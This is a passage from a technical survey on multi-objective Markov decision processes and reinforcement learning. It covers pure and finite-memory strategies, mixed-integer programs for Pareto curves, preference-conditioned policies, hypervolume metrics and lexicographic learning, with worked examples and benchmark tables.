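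Ordinary value iteration fails for the maximum because the expected cost from the next state does not contain enough information. Suppose the robot's largest cost so far is 20 and the largest cost still to come is 10 or 30 with equal probability. The expected maximum is (20 + 30)/2 = 25, but taking the larger of 20 and the expected future cost, also 20, gives 20. Zhang and colleagues therefore add the largest cost so far to the state.

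The misleading loop then returns. Once the robot has taken a step of cost 20, further steps of cost at most 20 add nothing, so it can circle forever instead of passing through a gateway of cost 30 to reach its goal. Zhang and colleagues limit the number of steps and charge a large penalty if the robot has not arrived by then. With a step limit, deleting actions is exact if the state includes the number of steps left, because the sum of gains ends with the actual outcome, leaving no unfulfilled prospect. But they also keep actions that are within a tolerance of the best at each step, and over 200 steps the losses can add up to 200 times the tolerance.

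In one of the grids, the robot has to pass through one of two gateways, which cost 90 and 30, while every other step costs 20. The limit is 200 steps, and the penalty for missing it is 10⁶. The computed strategy uses the gateway that costs 30. The penalty is a large weight used in place of a priority, and it has the drawbacks of such weights. If a route had a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing the limit, the penalty would add 10 to its expected cost, which equals the difference between the cheaper gateway and an ordinary step.

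## Strategies without randomisation or with little memory

Most points on a Pareto curve lie between corners, and the strategies that reach them usually need randomisation, memory, or both. Designers often want to avoid both, and Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019) list several reasons in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs*. A randomised controller can behave differently in every test run, which makes faults hard to reproduce. Many people object to choosing a patient's treatment at random, and a manufacturer wants every copy of a product to have the same design. Small devices may also lack the storage for strategies that need a lot of memory.

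### Achievable sets with gaps

Delgrange and colleagues illustrate the effect with a process that has two targets, A and B. In the start state, action β leads to visits to both targets with probability 0.7 and to neither otherwise. Action α leads to a state t with two further actions, δ and γ. Action δ leads to B, where the process stays. Action γ leads to A, after which the process returns to t with probability 0.8 and otherwise stops.

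The Pareto-optimal payoff vectors of pure memoryless strategies are (0, 1) for δ, (1, 0) for γ and (0.7, 0.7) for β. These strategies cannot mix the vectors, so their achievable set consists of the points that are at or below one of the three in both coordinates. This set is not convex, because it does not contain (0.85, 0.35), the midpoint of (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.7).

A pure strategy with one bit of memory can do better than β on both targets. It plays γ on its first visit to t and δ after that, which gives (1, 0.8). If strategies may also randomise, the Pareto curve is the segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0.8).

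Maximising a weighted sum can miss Pareto-optimal points when the set of achievable vectors is not convex. Suppose that β succeeded with probability 0.4 instead of 0.7. The vector (0.4, 0.4) would still lie on the curve for pure memoryless strategies, since each of the other two vectors has a 0 in one component. But for weights w and 1 − w it scores 0.4, and the better of the other two scores at least 0.5, so no weights select it, even though it is the only one of the three with a positive probability for both targets.

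### Why the decision becomes hard

Delgrange and colleagues prove that deciding whether a pure memoryless strategy achieves a given vector is NP-complete, even with two payoffs. Checking a proposed strategy takes polynomial time, but a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one would imply P = NP. Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger had proved the same for discounted sums in 2006.

The proof uses the subset sum problem, the problem of deciding whether some subset of given whole numbers adds up to exactly z. For the numbers 2, 3 and 7, which add up to 12, the process moves from the start to one of three states with probabilities 2/12, 3/12 and 7/12. In each state the strategy chooses between the targets G₁ and G₂. The probability of reaching G₁ is the sum of the numbers for the states where the strategy chooses G₁, divided by 12. Since every play reaches one target, the two probabilities add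 up to 1, so a strategy that achieves (z/12, 1 − z/12) must reach the targets with exactly these probabilities.

For z = 9, the strategy chooses G₁ in the states for 2 and 7. For z = 8, no pure strategy works, because no subset adds up to 8. A randomised strategy works if it chooses G₁ with probability 2/3 in every state. Memory would not help a pure strategy, because each play passes through only one of the three states, and only once.

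The proof depends on exact values, and approximate solutions are much easier to find. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an algorithm that finds near-optimal pure strategies for numerical queries in time polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. The algorithm also handles cost limits that must hold with probability 1 or at every moment of a play.

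### A mixed-integer program

Many of the models that Delgrange and colleagues tested have more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ pure memoryless strategies, so trying them all is impossible. They use a mixed-integer program instead, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For total rewards, it begins with the flow equations for the visit frequencies y(s, a). It then adds a variable b(s, a) for each state-action pair, which must be 0 or 1, and the constraints

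Σₐ b(s, a) = 1 and y(s, a) ≤ V(s) · b(s, a).

Here V(s) is an upper bound on the expected number of visits to s. If b(s, a) is 0, the strategy never uses a in s, and exactly one action remains in each state. If the variables b(s, a) could take fractional values, the program would be equivalent to the ordinary linear program, whose solutions randomise.

Some rewards stop counting once the play reaches a target that it can leave again. Frequencies alone do not separate the visits before the target from those after it, so a second program computes values instead. The variable xᵢ(s) is a lower bound on the i-th payoff from state s, and xᵢ(s, a) is the contribution of action a:

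xᵢ(s, a) ≤ Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · (rᵢ(s, a, s′) + xᵢ(s′))

xᵢ(s, a) ≤ U · b(s, a)

xᵢ(s) ≤ Σₐ xᵢ(s, a)

Here rᵢ(s, a, s′) is the reward for the transition and U is a bound on the payoff. Every unselected action contributes at most 0. The final constraint requires xᵢ(s₀) to reach the i-th component of the given vector. This program needs a set of value variables for each payoff, and in the tests it was slower on almost every model.

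Loops cause the same problem here as in the lexicographic method. If the selected action leads from s back to s without a reward, the constraints reduce to xᵢ(s) ≤ xᵢ(s), which any value satisfies. The program could then count a strategy as reaching a target that it never reaches. Delgrange and colleagues therefore add variables that mark the states in which the strategy gets stuck, and set the values of those states to 0. To force the marks, they send one unit of flow into each end component, spread over its states. The flow can leave only through selected actions that exit the component or at marked states. If the strategy loops forever among unmarked states, the flow cannot leave and the program has no solution.

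The method approximates a whole curve by solving one program per region of the payoff space. Each program maximises a weighted sum over the vectors in its region, so it can find points that maximising weighted sums over the whole space would miss. In the modified example above, restricting the search to vectors with both components at least 0.01 leaves only (0.4, 0.4). The search continues in the gaps between the vectors found until every remaining gap is within the tolerance.

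### A fixed amount of memory

The same program can find pure strategies with up to K memory states. Delgrange and colleagues apply it to a product process whose states are pairs (s, m) of a state and a memory state, and whose actions are pairs (a, m′) of an action and the next memory state. A pure memoryless strategy in the product corresponds to a pure strategy with K memory states in the original process. The product has K times as many states and K times as many actions in each, so the number of yes-or-no variables grows by a factor of K². A simpler memory, such as a counter that can only stay the same or increase by one, keeps the program smaller.

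No fixed K is enough for all vectors. Suppose that α leads to target A, while β leads to target B with probability 1/2 and otherwise back to the same state. A pure strategy achieves (1/2ᵏ, 1 − 1/2ᵏ) by playing β k times and then α, and it needs k + 1 memory states to count the attempts. A randomised strategy can instead choose once at the start, playing α with probability 1/2ᵏ and β forever otherwise.

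Delgrange and colleagues implemented their method in Storm and used Gurobi, a commercial solver, for the mixed-integer programs. They tested it on 13 benchmarks with 8 processor cores, 16 GB of memory and a time limit of two hours. The table gives some of the running times for pure memoryless strategies. The tolerance is a fraction of each payoff's range.

| Model | States | Payoffs | Tolerance 1% | Tolerance 0.1% |
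|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power manager | 1,272 | 2 | 17 s | 315 s |
| Power manager | 1,696 | 2 | 82 s | over 2 hours |
| Rover | about 40,000 | 2 | 258 s | 3,105 s |
| Drone | about 200,000 | 2 | 400 s | 5,799 s |
| Drone | about 400,000 | 2 | 3,546 s | over 2 hours |
| Job scheduling | 117 | 3 | 2,042 s | over 2 hours |
| Mutual exclusion | 1,795 | 3 | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |

The number of states does not predict the running time well. The scheduling model with 117 states took five times as long as the drone model with 200,000. A finer tolerance increases the running time because the curve consists of separate points. For the rover, the program found 47 points at 1% and 472 at 0.1%. For comparison, the weighted-sum algorithm of Forejt and colleagues needed 12.7 seconds for the ordinary curve of a model with more than 900,000 states.

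Storm uses exact arithmetic to check every strategy that Gurobi returns, so the points Storm reports are achievable. A rounding error in Gurobi can still cause it to miss a better strategy, and the exact check cannot detect that.

On a model of a polling system, pure strategies with two memory states and a single switch between them came much closer to the ordinary curve than memoryless ones did. They even did better than pure strategies that remember which targets they have visited, although that memory would be enough for optimal strategies if randomisation were allowed.

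### Memory in place of randomness

With discounted sums, a pure strategy can often replace randomisation by varying its actions over time. For example, suppose a process has one state, discount factor 1/2, and two actions, a with reward (1, 0) and b with reward (0, 1). The two discounted payoffs always add up to 2. Pure memoryless strategies give only (2, 0) and (0, 2). Alternating between a and b, starting with a, gives 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 for the first payoff and 2/3 for the second.

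Pure strategies can reach every point of the segment. To get a first payoff of x, a strategy can follow a binary expansion x = d₀ + d₁/2 + d₂/4 + …, playing a at step t if dₜ is 1 and b otherwise. It only needs to remember the remainder r, the first payoff still needed, measured from the current step. It plays a if r is at least 1, and the new remainder is 2(r − 1) after a and 2r after b. For x = 4/3, the remainder alternates between 4/3 and 2/3, so two memory states are enough. For any fraction m/n, the remainders are multiples of 1/n between 0 and 2, so there are at most 2n + 1 of them. An irrational value such as √2 requires infinite memory.

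With the discount factor 1/3, however, no pure strategy achieves (3/4, 3/4). The two payoffs add up to 3/2. A pure strategy that starts with a earns at least 1 on the first payoff, and one that starts with b earns at most 1/2, so none earns 3/4.

With the factor 2/3 there are no gaps, but achieving a simple fraction can require infinite memory. The remainder is multiplied by 3/2 at each step. Starting from x = 1/2, the sequence continues 3/4, 9/8, 3/16, 9/32. Each step doubles the denominator, whichever action the strategy plays, so no remainder recurs. A pure strategy with finite memory eventually repeats its actions in a cycle, which would make the remainders repeat. A pure strategy therefore needs infinite memory to achieve the vector (1/2, 5/2), while a memoryless randomised strategy achieves it by playing a with probability 1/6. If the factor is 1/n, multiplying by n never enlarges a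 denominator. This is consistent with the finding by Chatterjee and colleagues that finite memory suffices for such factors in processes without chance.

It can be very difficult to decide whether a pure strategy achieves a given payoff vector. Suppose a one-state process has an action for each number d in a finite set of integers, and that this action pays (d, −d). A pure strategy achieves (t, −t) exactly when the discounted sum of its numbers is t. Deciding whether such a sequence of numbers exists is the target discounted-sum problem, which remains open (Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues, 2026, *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem*). The problem is easy if 1/λ is an integer, because a finite automaton can then track the remainders. An algorithm that decided achievability by pure strategies for every discount factor would solve the open problem. For randomised strategies, the linear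 program decides achievability in polynomial time.

Restricting strategies to finite memory makes a closely related problem solvable. Bertrand and colleagues maximise the probability that the discounted sum of a play equals the target t exactly. They prove that in a finite Markov chain, a play with infinitely many different remainders hits the target with probability 0. An automaton that tracks finitely many remainders is therefore enough, and an optimal finite-memory strategy need not randomise. They also give a process in which a strategy with infinite memory hits the target with probability 1, while every finite-memory strategy hits it with probability 0.

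### When a strategy needs both

Memory can replace randomness in the discounted example because a single play can collect some of each payoff. It cannot do so if each play can satisfy only one of the requirements. In the example with the states p and q from the section on achievability, the strategy tosses a coin once and remembers the result. Etessami and colleagues use a similar process to show that a strategy can need both memory and randomness even if the query only requires a positive probability of visiting each of the two states infinitely often.

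Each requirement is easy to satisfy alone, even with probability 1. Memoryless strategies fail on the pair for the reason given there. Pure strategies also fail, even with unlimited memory, because the process involves no chance, so a pure strategy produces a single play. The query contains no specific probabilities, so the need for both memory and randomisation does not come from having to achieve exact values.

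A pure strategy can sometimes use the randomness of the process instead of randomising its own choices. In the game show of Berthon and colleagues, the best strategy for the bike wins the bike with probability 1 and the surfboard with probability 1/3, and the best strategy for the surfboard swaps these probabilities. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the two strategies would win each prize with probability 2/3. A contestant can get the same probabilities without a coin by taking pair 2 and rolling the green die once.

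Main and Randour prove that if the expected payoffs are finite under every strategy, a decision maker can reach any vector in the payoff set by drawing one of finitely many pure strategies at the start. Some problems still require memory. For mean payoffs on single plays, the two-loop example requires infinite memory even with randomisation.

### Remembering which targets a play has visited

The memoryless strategies for reachability relied on the process never leaving a target. If it can leave, a strategy may have to remember which targets it has already visited. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014) show how much memory this can take in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*. In their example, chance picks left or right k times in a row, and then the strategy picks left or right k times. Each round i has two targets, one containing the left-hand states of that round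 in both halves and the other containing the right-hand states.

To visit all 2k targets with probability 1, the strategy must pick the opposite of what chance picked in every round. Chance has 2ᵏ possible sequences, and each requires a different reply. If two sequences could lead to the same memory state after chance's last pick, the strategy would continue identically after both, and after at least one of them it would miss a target with positive probability. It therefore needs at least 2ᵏ memory states, or 2^(q/2) for q targets, which is 1,024 for 20 targets. Randomisation does not reduce this number.

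Deciding whether a strategy can visit every target with probability 1 is PSPACE-complete, as mentioned in the section on lexicographic strategies. Randour and colleagues prove the hardness with logical formulas in which "there is" and "for all" alternate. The strategy picks the values of the "there is" variables and a fair coin picks the others. Each clause of the formula is a target, which the play visits when one of the clause's conditions becomes true. Some strategy visits every target with probability 1 exactly when the formula is true. For a fixed number of targets, the problem can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the process.

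Much less memory is enough if the targets are nested, meaning that each contains the one before it. For example, targets are nested when a play should earn a reward of at least 5 at some step with probability 0.95 and a reward of at least 10 at some step with probability 0.5. A strategy then only has to remember the smallest target it has visited, since that visit counts for all the larger ones. Randour and colleagues make q + 1 copies of the process, one for each possible value of this memory, and solve the reachability program on the copies in polynomial time.

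Some nested problems need memory that grows with q. Suppose that actions a₃, a₂ and a₁ succeed with probabilities 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2 and lead to a dead end otherwise. Success with aᵢ leads to state tᵢ. The process returns to the choice of action after t₃ or t₂, but not after t₁. The largest target contains all three states, the next contains t₂ and t₁, and the smallest contains only t₁. They must be reached with probabilities of at least 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, respectively. The only solution is to play a₃, then a₂, then a₁. Any other first action fails the first requirement, and any later deviation lowers one of the other probabilities below its required value.

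### Where a finite-memory strategy randomises

By Kuhn's theorem, it makes no difference whether a decision maker randomises once at the start or at every step, but this equivalence can require infinite memory. Main and Randour study how much of it still holds for strategies that a finite machine can carry out. Such a machine uses its current memory state to choose the next action and updates that state after each step. It can randomise its initial memory state, its actions and its memory updates.

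A machine that randomises only at the start draws one of finitely many pure strategies, and a machine that randomises only its actions can always reproduce the resulting behaviour. The converse is false, since a fresh coin toss at every step produces infinitely many different plays. Randomising both the start and the actions allows more behaviours than randomising the actions alone. Random memory updates allow others that the first two kinds of randomness do not, but a machine that randomises only its updates cannot randomise its first action. Random updates combined with either of the other two kinds can reproduce every behaviour that all three allow together.

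Changing where a machine randomises can greatly increase the memory it needs, even when the conversion is possible. Suppose a machine draws one of ten pure strategies at the start, each with two memory states. A machine that randomises over actions instead must track which of the ten are still possible given the actions played so far, and which memory state each would be in. This gives up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Main and Randour prove that such exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable, including in Markov decision processes. A memory limit therefore means little unless the designer also specifies where the machine may randomise.

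Main and Randour call two strategies equivalent only if they give every event the same probability, but strategies that are not equivalent may still have the same expected payoffs. With the discount factor 1/2, a coin toss at every step gives the same expected payoffs as playing a once and then b forever (see the section on achievability). In games against an opponent, the difference can decide who wins. *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?* (2010) describes a game in which a strategy with four memory states and random updates wins with probability 1. No finite-memory strategy that randomises only at the start wins with probability 1, and if the player has to reach the goal infinitely often, every such strategy has value 0.

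## Learning Pareto and lexicographic strategies from samples

All the methods so far assume known transition probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the decision maker does not know them and must learn a strategy by trying actions and recording what happens. Each recorded step, or sample, consists of a state, an action, a reward vector and the next state. In a small process, one can estimate the probabilities by counting and then apply the earlier methods. Counting fails for a robot whose state is a list of joint angles and speeds, because it almost never returns to exactly the same state. In such cases, learning algorithms estimate payoffs or improve strategies directly, usually with neural networks.

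Q-learning, a standard algorithm for one discounted payoff, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the best payoff after taking action a in state s. After each sample, it moves this estimate a little towards

r + λ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. In a finite process, the estimates converge to the true values if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and reduces the size of its corrections suitably.

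### One strategy per weight vector

The simplest way to learn a Pareto curve is to choose a list of weight vectors and run an ordinary learner for each, with the weighted sum of the payoffs as its reward. One then runs each learned strategy many times to estimate its payoff vector and deletes the dominated strategies.

The weights affect only how the learner scores a sample, so samples gathered for one weight vector can also be used for others. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (Thakar, Dixit and Tumer, 2026) compares its method with MORL/D, which shares samples this way and adjusts the weights during training.

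Even with shared samples, many training runs are redundant. In the three-action example, let w be the weight on P₁ and 1 − w the weight on P₂. Action a₂ is best for w below 3/8, a₁ is best for w above 5/6, and a₃ is best in between. Training 100 strategies for 100 values of w would therefore find only three payoff vectors, and mixtures of these give the rest of the curve.

### One strategy for all weights

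A second design trains one neural network that takes both the state and the weights as input. During training, the software draws weight vectors at random and improves the network for each. Afterwards, a user can enter any weights and get a strategy without further learning.

Weighted sums work badly with this design. In the three-action example, the best strategy jumps from a₂ to a₃ at w = 3/8, where every mixture of the two is optimal. The network has to approximate sudden jumps, and the weights do not determine which point on a side of the curve it should reach.

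Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, replace the weighted sum with a function of the shortfalls from a "utopia point" I. Each component of I is at least as large as the best achievable value of that payoff. For positive weights ωₖ that add up to 1, the strategy minimises

η · log Σₖ exp(ωₖ · (Iₖ − fₖ) / η),

where fₖ is the expected value of the k-th payoff and η is a small positive number. As η approaches 0, the expression approaches the largest weighted shortfall, so the strategy concentrates on the payoff that lags furthest behind.

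In the three-action example with I = (0.6, 0.8) and equal weights, the vector that minimizes the largest shortfall is (0.375, 0.575), which is 0.225 short in both components. With η = 0.1, the optimum is about (0.439, 0.537). Both points lie between the endpoints of a side of the curve, so neither is the only maximizer of any weighted sum.

Kubo and colleagues prove that each choice of weights has exactly one best payoff vector. If there were two, their midpoint would score better than both, unless one was larger in every component, in which case the other would not be optimal. They also prove that every point of the Pareto curve is optimal for some weights, and that the optimal vector changes gradually with the weights as long as each weight stays above a fixed minimum.

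Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Compute the payoff vector of the current strategy.
2. Find how quickly the expression above would fall if each payoff rose slightly. Use these rates as the weights of an ordinary weighted sum.
3. Improve the strategy for this weighted sum, with a penalty for moving far from the current strategy.

If the strategy in the three-action example starts by choosing each action with probability 1/3, its payoffs are about (0.37, 0.43), and with η = 0.1 the rates are in the ratio 0.34 to 0.66. With these rates as weights, the actions score 0.20, 0.53 and 0.50, so a₁ loses probability to the other two. The rates change as the payoffs do, and at the optimum they are proportional to (3/8, 5/8), so a₂ and a₃ tie.

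After k rounds, the error in the score is at most a constant divided by k. All these proofs are for finite processes with discounted payoffs and known transition probabilities. Kubo and colleagues do not prove anything about the neural network version, which learns from samples and also has to estimate the utopia point.

### Search guided by reference points

A third design searches for one payoff vector at a time and uses the results to decide where to look next. With two payoffs, it works as follows:

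1. Optimise each payoff on its own to find the ends of the curve.
2. Pick a region that may still contain unknown points of the curve, and take its lower corner as the reference point.
3. Learn a strategy that maximises the smallest margin by which its payoffs exceed the reference point.
4. If the margin is positive, add the new vector and split the region. Otherwise, no strategy exceeds the reference point in both components, so close the region.

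This search can find points that weighted sums miss. The previous section described pure memoryless strategies with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), and no weights make (0.4, 0.4) optimal. With the reference point (0, 0), the smallest margins of the three vectors are 0, 0 and 0.4, so the search finds (0.4, 0.4) first. The two remaining regions have the reference points (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4). None of the three vectors exceeds either point in both components, so the search ends.

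Step 3 is harder than ordinary learning because the smallest margin is not a sum of rewards. As with thresholds, the right action in one state can depend on the payoffs available in other states. In *Deterministic Pareto-Optimal Policy Synthesis for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Joshi, Lauffer and Seshia (2026) propose an update rule for pure strategies that uses a similar measure and takes the user's preferences as input.

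Step 4 also relies on the learner finding the best strategy. If training stops at a poor one, the search may close a region that contains achievable vectors and never return to it.

### Hypervolume

Researchers usually compare learned curves by their hypervolume. For two payoffs, they choose a reference point worse than all the vectors found and draw a rectangle from it to each vector. The hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together. With three payoffs it is a volume. A larger value is better, and adding a vector never lowers it.

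Changing the reference point can reverse the ranking of two learners. Suppose that learner A finds only (0.5, 0.5) in the three-action example and learner B finds (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8). With the reference point (0, 0), A scores 0.25 and B scores 0, because both of B's rectangles have no area. With the reference point (−1, −1), A scores 1.5 · 1.5 = 2.25. B's rectangles have areas 1.6 and 1.8 and overlap in an area of 1, so B scores 2.4.

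The hypervolume of a finite set of vectors also ignores mixtures. The three pure strategies give a hypervolume of 0.25 with the reference point (0, 0), while the area under the whole curve is 0.35. A learner can approach 0.35 by adding points along the sides of the curve, but a decision maker who can choose randomly between the pure strategies at the start gains nothing from these points. One cannot tell from the hypervolume alone which part of the curve is missing.

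Researchers therefore report other scores too. Expected utility takes the best weighted sum in the set for each of many weight vectors and averages the results. Points inside a side do not raise it. Sparsity is the average distance between neighbouring points, and lower values are better.

### Scores of the single strategy

Kubo and colleagues tested their network on eight discrete-action tasks from MO-Gymnasium, a collection of test problems with several payoffs. Each method trained for 2 million steps with eight random seeds. The table shows average ranks among six methods, where 1 is best.

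| Method | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubo and colleagues, full method | 1.75 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| Kubo and colleagues, simpler variant | 3.00 | 3.50 | 2.62 |
| PreCo | 3.75 | 3.38 | 4.75 |
| C-MORL | 4.12 | 3.62 | 2.38 |
| CAPQL | 4.12 | 3.50 | 3.25 |
| Weighted sums | 4.25 | 3.88 | 4.75 |

The full method leads clearly on hypervolume but only narrowly on expected utility, where the margins of error (about 0.5) exceed its lead over the next method. Part of its hypervolume lead may therefore come from points that mixtures would also reach. Ranks do not measure how large the differences are on any one task.

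The full method was hard to run stably with continuous actions, so Kubo and colleagues used the simpler variant for eight simulated robot tasks. Among methods that also learn a model of the process, it had an average rank of 1.25 out of 3 on both hypervolume and expected utility. Among methods that don't, it tied with COLA on hypervolume.

### Extracting a curve after training

Often a designer trains a robot for speed and only later asks for energy efficiency. Thakar and colleagues start from separate strategies, each trained for one payoff, and build the curve without retraining them. Their method, MAPEX, uses the stored samples and each strategy's critic, a network that estimates payoffs. It repeats these steps:

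1. Pick a gap between two neighbouring vectors on the current curve, favouring wide gaps.
2. Take the midpoint of the gap and scale it to length 1. Its components are the target weights.
3. Draw stored samples from each original learner in proportion to these weights.
4. For each sample, estimate how much better its action is for each payoff than the new strategy's own action. Add up these advantages with the target weights.
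5. Train the new strategy to imitate the stored actions, giving exponentially more influence to those with a larger weighted advantage.

The new strategy is first trained to imitate the average of its two neighbours, because critics are unreliable for actions unlike those in their training samples.

The target weights in step 2 depend on the units of the payoffs. For the neighbours (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8), the midpoint (0.3, 0.4) gives the weights (0.6, 0.8), under which a₃ is best. If we measure the second payoff in units ten times smaller, the midpoint becomes (0.3, 4), and the resulting weights make a₂ best, which is already on the curve. The weighted-sum algorithm of Forejt and colleagues avoids this dependence on units by choosing weights for which the two neighbours tie.

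On a simulated hopping robot, MAPEX needed about 100 new samples to reach hypervolumes that took MOPDERL, a method that combines learning with evolutionary search, about 100,000. According to the abstract, MAPEX needs 0.001% as many samples as other methods, but these figures imply 0.1%. They exclude the samples used to train the original strategies, and they also appear to exclude the episodes that MAPEX uses to measure each new strategy.

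Each method had the same budget of 4 million steps, or 2 million for the swimmer, including the original training. The table gives the hypervolumes in millions.

| Robot | MAPEX | MOPDERL | MORL/D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 11.9 | 14.6 | 14.1 |
| Hopper | 3.34 | 3.17 | 4.31 |
| Swimmer | 0.178 | 0.241 | 0.093 |
| Walker | 3.09 | 3.47 | 6.52 |
| Half-cheetah | 11.0 | 15.5 | 18.8 |

MAPEX is never the best and has the worst sparsity on all five robots, although Thakar and colleagues call the curves comparable. It is useful mainly when the single-payoff strategies already exist. Sparsity alone can be misleading. On the swimmer, MORL/D has by far the best sparsity, 2.9 against 30.0 and 49.5, but the lowest hypervolume, probably because its points crowd into a small part of the curve.

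All these results are empirical and cover two payoffs. MAPEX cannot produce behaviour that is missing from the stored samples. Thakar and colleagues warn that it may fail when the original strategies are qualitatively different, for example when one walks on two legs and the other crawls.

### Why priorities are harder to learn

Estimation errors affect weighted sums only mildly. If the weights add up to 1 and every estimated payoff is within 0.01 of the truth, the action with the best estimated weighted sum is at most 0.02 worse than the best action. The loss shrinks as the errors shrink.

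With lexicographic priorities, however, a small estimation error can cause a much larger loss, because it can change which strategy looks optimal. In the earlier example with actions c, d and e, which earn (4, 1), (4, 3) and (3, 10), suppose that the learner estimates the first payoffs of c and d as 4.02 and 3.99. If it takes the highest estimate, it chooses c instead of d and loses 2 on the second payoff. More samples do not help, because the true first payoffs of c and d are equal and chance decides which estimate is higher. The learner cannot confirm from samples that two payoffs are exactly equal, although it can detect a difference.

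A tolerance of the right size solves this problem. With a tolerance of 0.1, the learner keeps both c and d and then correctly chooses d. With a tolerance above 1, it also keeps e and chooses it for its payoff of 10. The tolerance has to be larger than the estimation errors and smaller than the real differences, which the learner does not know.

### Learning with tolerances

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) extends Q-learning with a tolerance τ. The learner keeps one estimate Qᵢ(s, a) for each payoff. In each state, it filters the actions payoff by payoff, keeping those within τ of the highest estimate, similar to the slack rule of Wray and colleagues. It then picks one of the remaining actions at random, but with a slowly falling probability it tries any action instead.

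The update for the i-th payoff moves Qᵢ(s, a) towards

rᵢ + λᵢ · max Qᵢ(s′, a′),

where a′ runs only over the actions that pass the filters for payoffs 1 to i − 1 in s′. In the example, this keeps the 10 from action e out of the estimates for earlier states, because the strategy will never collect it.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal strategy in finite processes with bounded rewards, if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and τ is small enough. As stated, the condition on τ requires it to be positive and smaller than the difference between the values of any two actions in the same state. No τ satisfies this if two actions tie, and if none tie, the first payoff alone determines the strategy. The theorem is therefore interesting only if the condition is meant only for pairs with different values. Even then,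 they acknowledge, one generally cannot determine in advance how small τ must be.

For any positive τ, they prove a weaker guarantee. If all payoffs share the discount factor λ, the loss on each of the first two payoffs is eventually at most τ/(1 − λ), the same bound as for the slack rule. The guarantee does not extend to the third payoff. Suppose two actions earn (1, 0, 5) and (0.99, 1, 0), and τ is 0.05. Both actions pass the first filter, but only the second action passes the next one, so the learner loses 5 on the third payoff.

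Filtering requires the learner to compare all actions, which is impossible when actions are continuous, like the force of a motor. Skalse and colleagues therefore also adapt policy gradient methods, which adjust the parameters of a strategy in the direction that raises its payoff fastest. Their version maximises each payoff while keeping the more important ones within a tolerance of the values already reached. Each of these constraints has a penalty weight, which grows as long as the strategy violates the constraint. In effect, the algorithm adjusts the weights during learning, whereas a weighted sum would need large weights from the start. It optimises all payoffs at once, with smaller steps for less important ones, and the tolerance shrinks to 0 over time.

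They prove that this version inherits the guarantees of the underlying method. With A2C, a common method, it converges to a local optimum in finite processes. With PPO, another common method, it converges close to a global optimum even with continuous states, assuming two-layer networks. The remaining error disappears only as the networks become infinitely wide.

Skalse and colleagues got mixed results in their experiments. In a grid with unsafe squares, the Q-network version was the safest method but earned no reward, while the two policy gradient versions earned the most. In a simulated road junction, all methods caused about as many collisions as random driving, although they reached the destination more often. The researchers describe this as failing gracefully, but a designer who ranks safety first may prefer a car that stays still if it cannot learn to avoid collisions. The algorithms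 also do not guarantee safety during learning.

### Projected gradients

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, enforce priorities on every update. They compute a gradient gᵢ for each payoff, which is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest. They then choose the direction d closest to the gradient of the least important payoff such that

gᵢ · d ≥ 0 for every more important payoff i.

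To a first approximation, the step then lowers none of the more important payoffs. For example, if g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), following g₂ would lower the first payoff, and the closest direction to g₂ that does not is (0, 1).

This step no longer improves the first payoff, so training could stall before that payoff reaches its best value. To avoid this, the algorithm draws a random number N before each update and considers only the N most important payoffs. When N is 1, it follows g₁. If the only permitted direction is 0, it reduces N by 1 and tries again.

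The default tolerance is 0, so the designer does not have to choose one, but the estimation problem remains. Near the best first payoff, the true g₁ is almost 0, so sampling noise can determine the direction of its estimate and therefore which steps the constraint blocks.

Qiu and colleagues prove that their method converges to a local or global lexicographic optimum for sufficiently smooth payoffs if the step size stays below a bound proportional to gᵢ · d. This bound is 0 whenever a constraint is active, as in the example above, so the theorem does not cover the steps where priorities matter most. The evidence for the method is mainly empirical. In a two-dimensional navigation task, it outperformed the policy gradient method of Skalse and colleagues and the projection algorithm from *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, which needs thresholds suited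 to the scale of the rewards.

### Lexicographic bandits

Stronger guarantees exist for bandits, which are processes with one state. In each of T rounds, the learner picks an action and observes a random reward vector. The regret for the i-th payoff is T times the expected i-th reward of the lexicographically optimal action minus the sum of the expected i-th rewards of the chosen actions. If the regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round tends to 0.

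*Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (2019) considers three learners with different prior information. The first has the best expected rewards. The second has, for each payoff, a number between the best and next-best expected rewards, which lets it recognise ties without proving that two values are equal. The third has neither.

*Beyond the Lower Bound* (Xue, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses a tolerance that shrinks as samples accumulate. Each action has a width c, and with high probability its estimated payoff is within c of the true payoff. After n samples, c is roughly proportional to 1/√n. The paper's algorithm, LexElim-Out, always tries the action with the largest c. It deletes actions whose estimated first payoff is more than 2c below the best, then moves on to the second payoff. It needs the number of actions that tie for the best to determine when to move on.

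Prioritising the first payoff can lead to large losses on the others. Suppose an action is worse than the optimal one by 0.01 on the first payoff and by 0.5 on the second. Detecting a difference of 0.01 takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 samples, with a loss of 0.5 on the second payoff each time.

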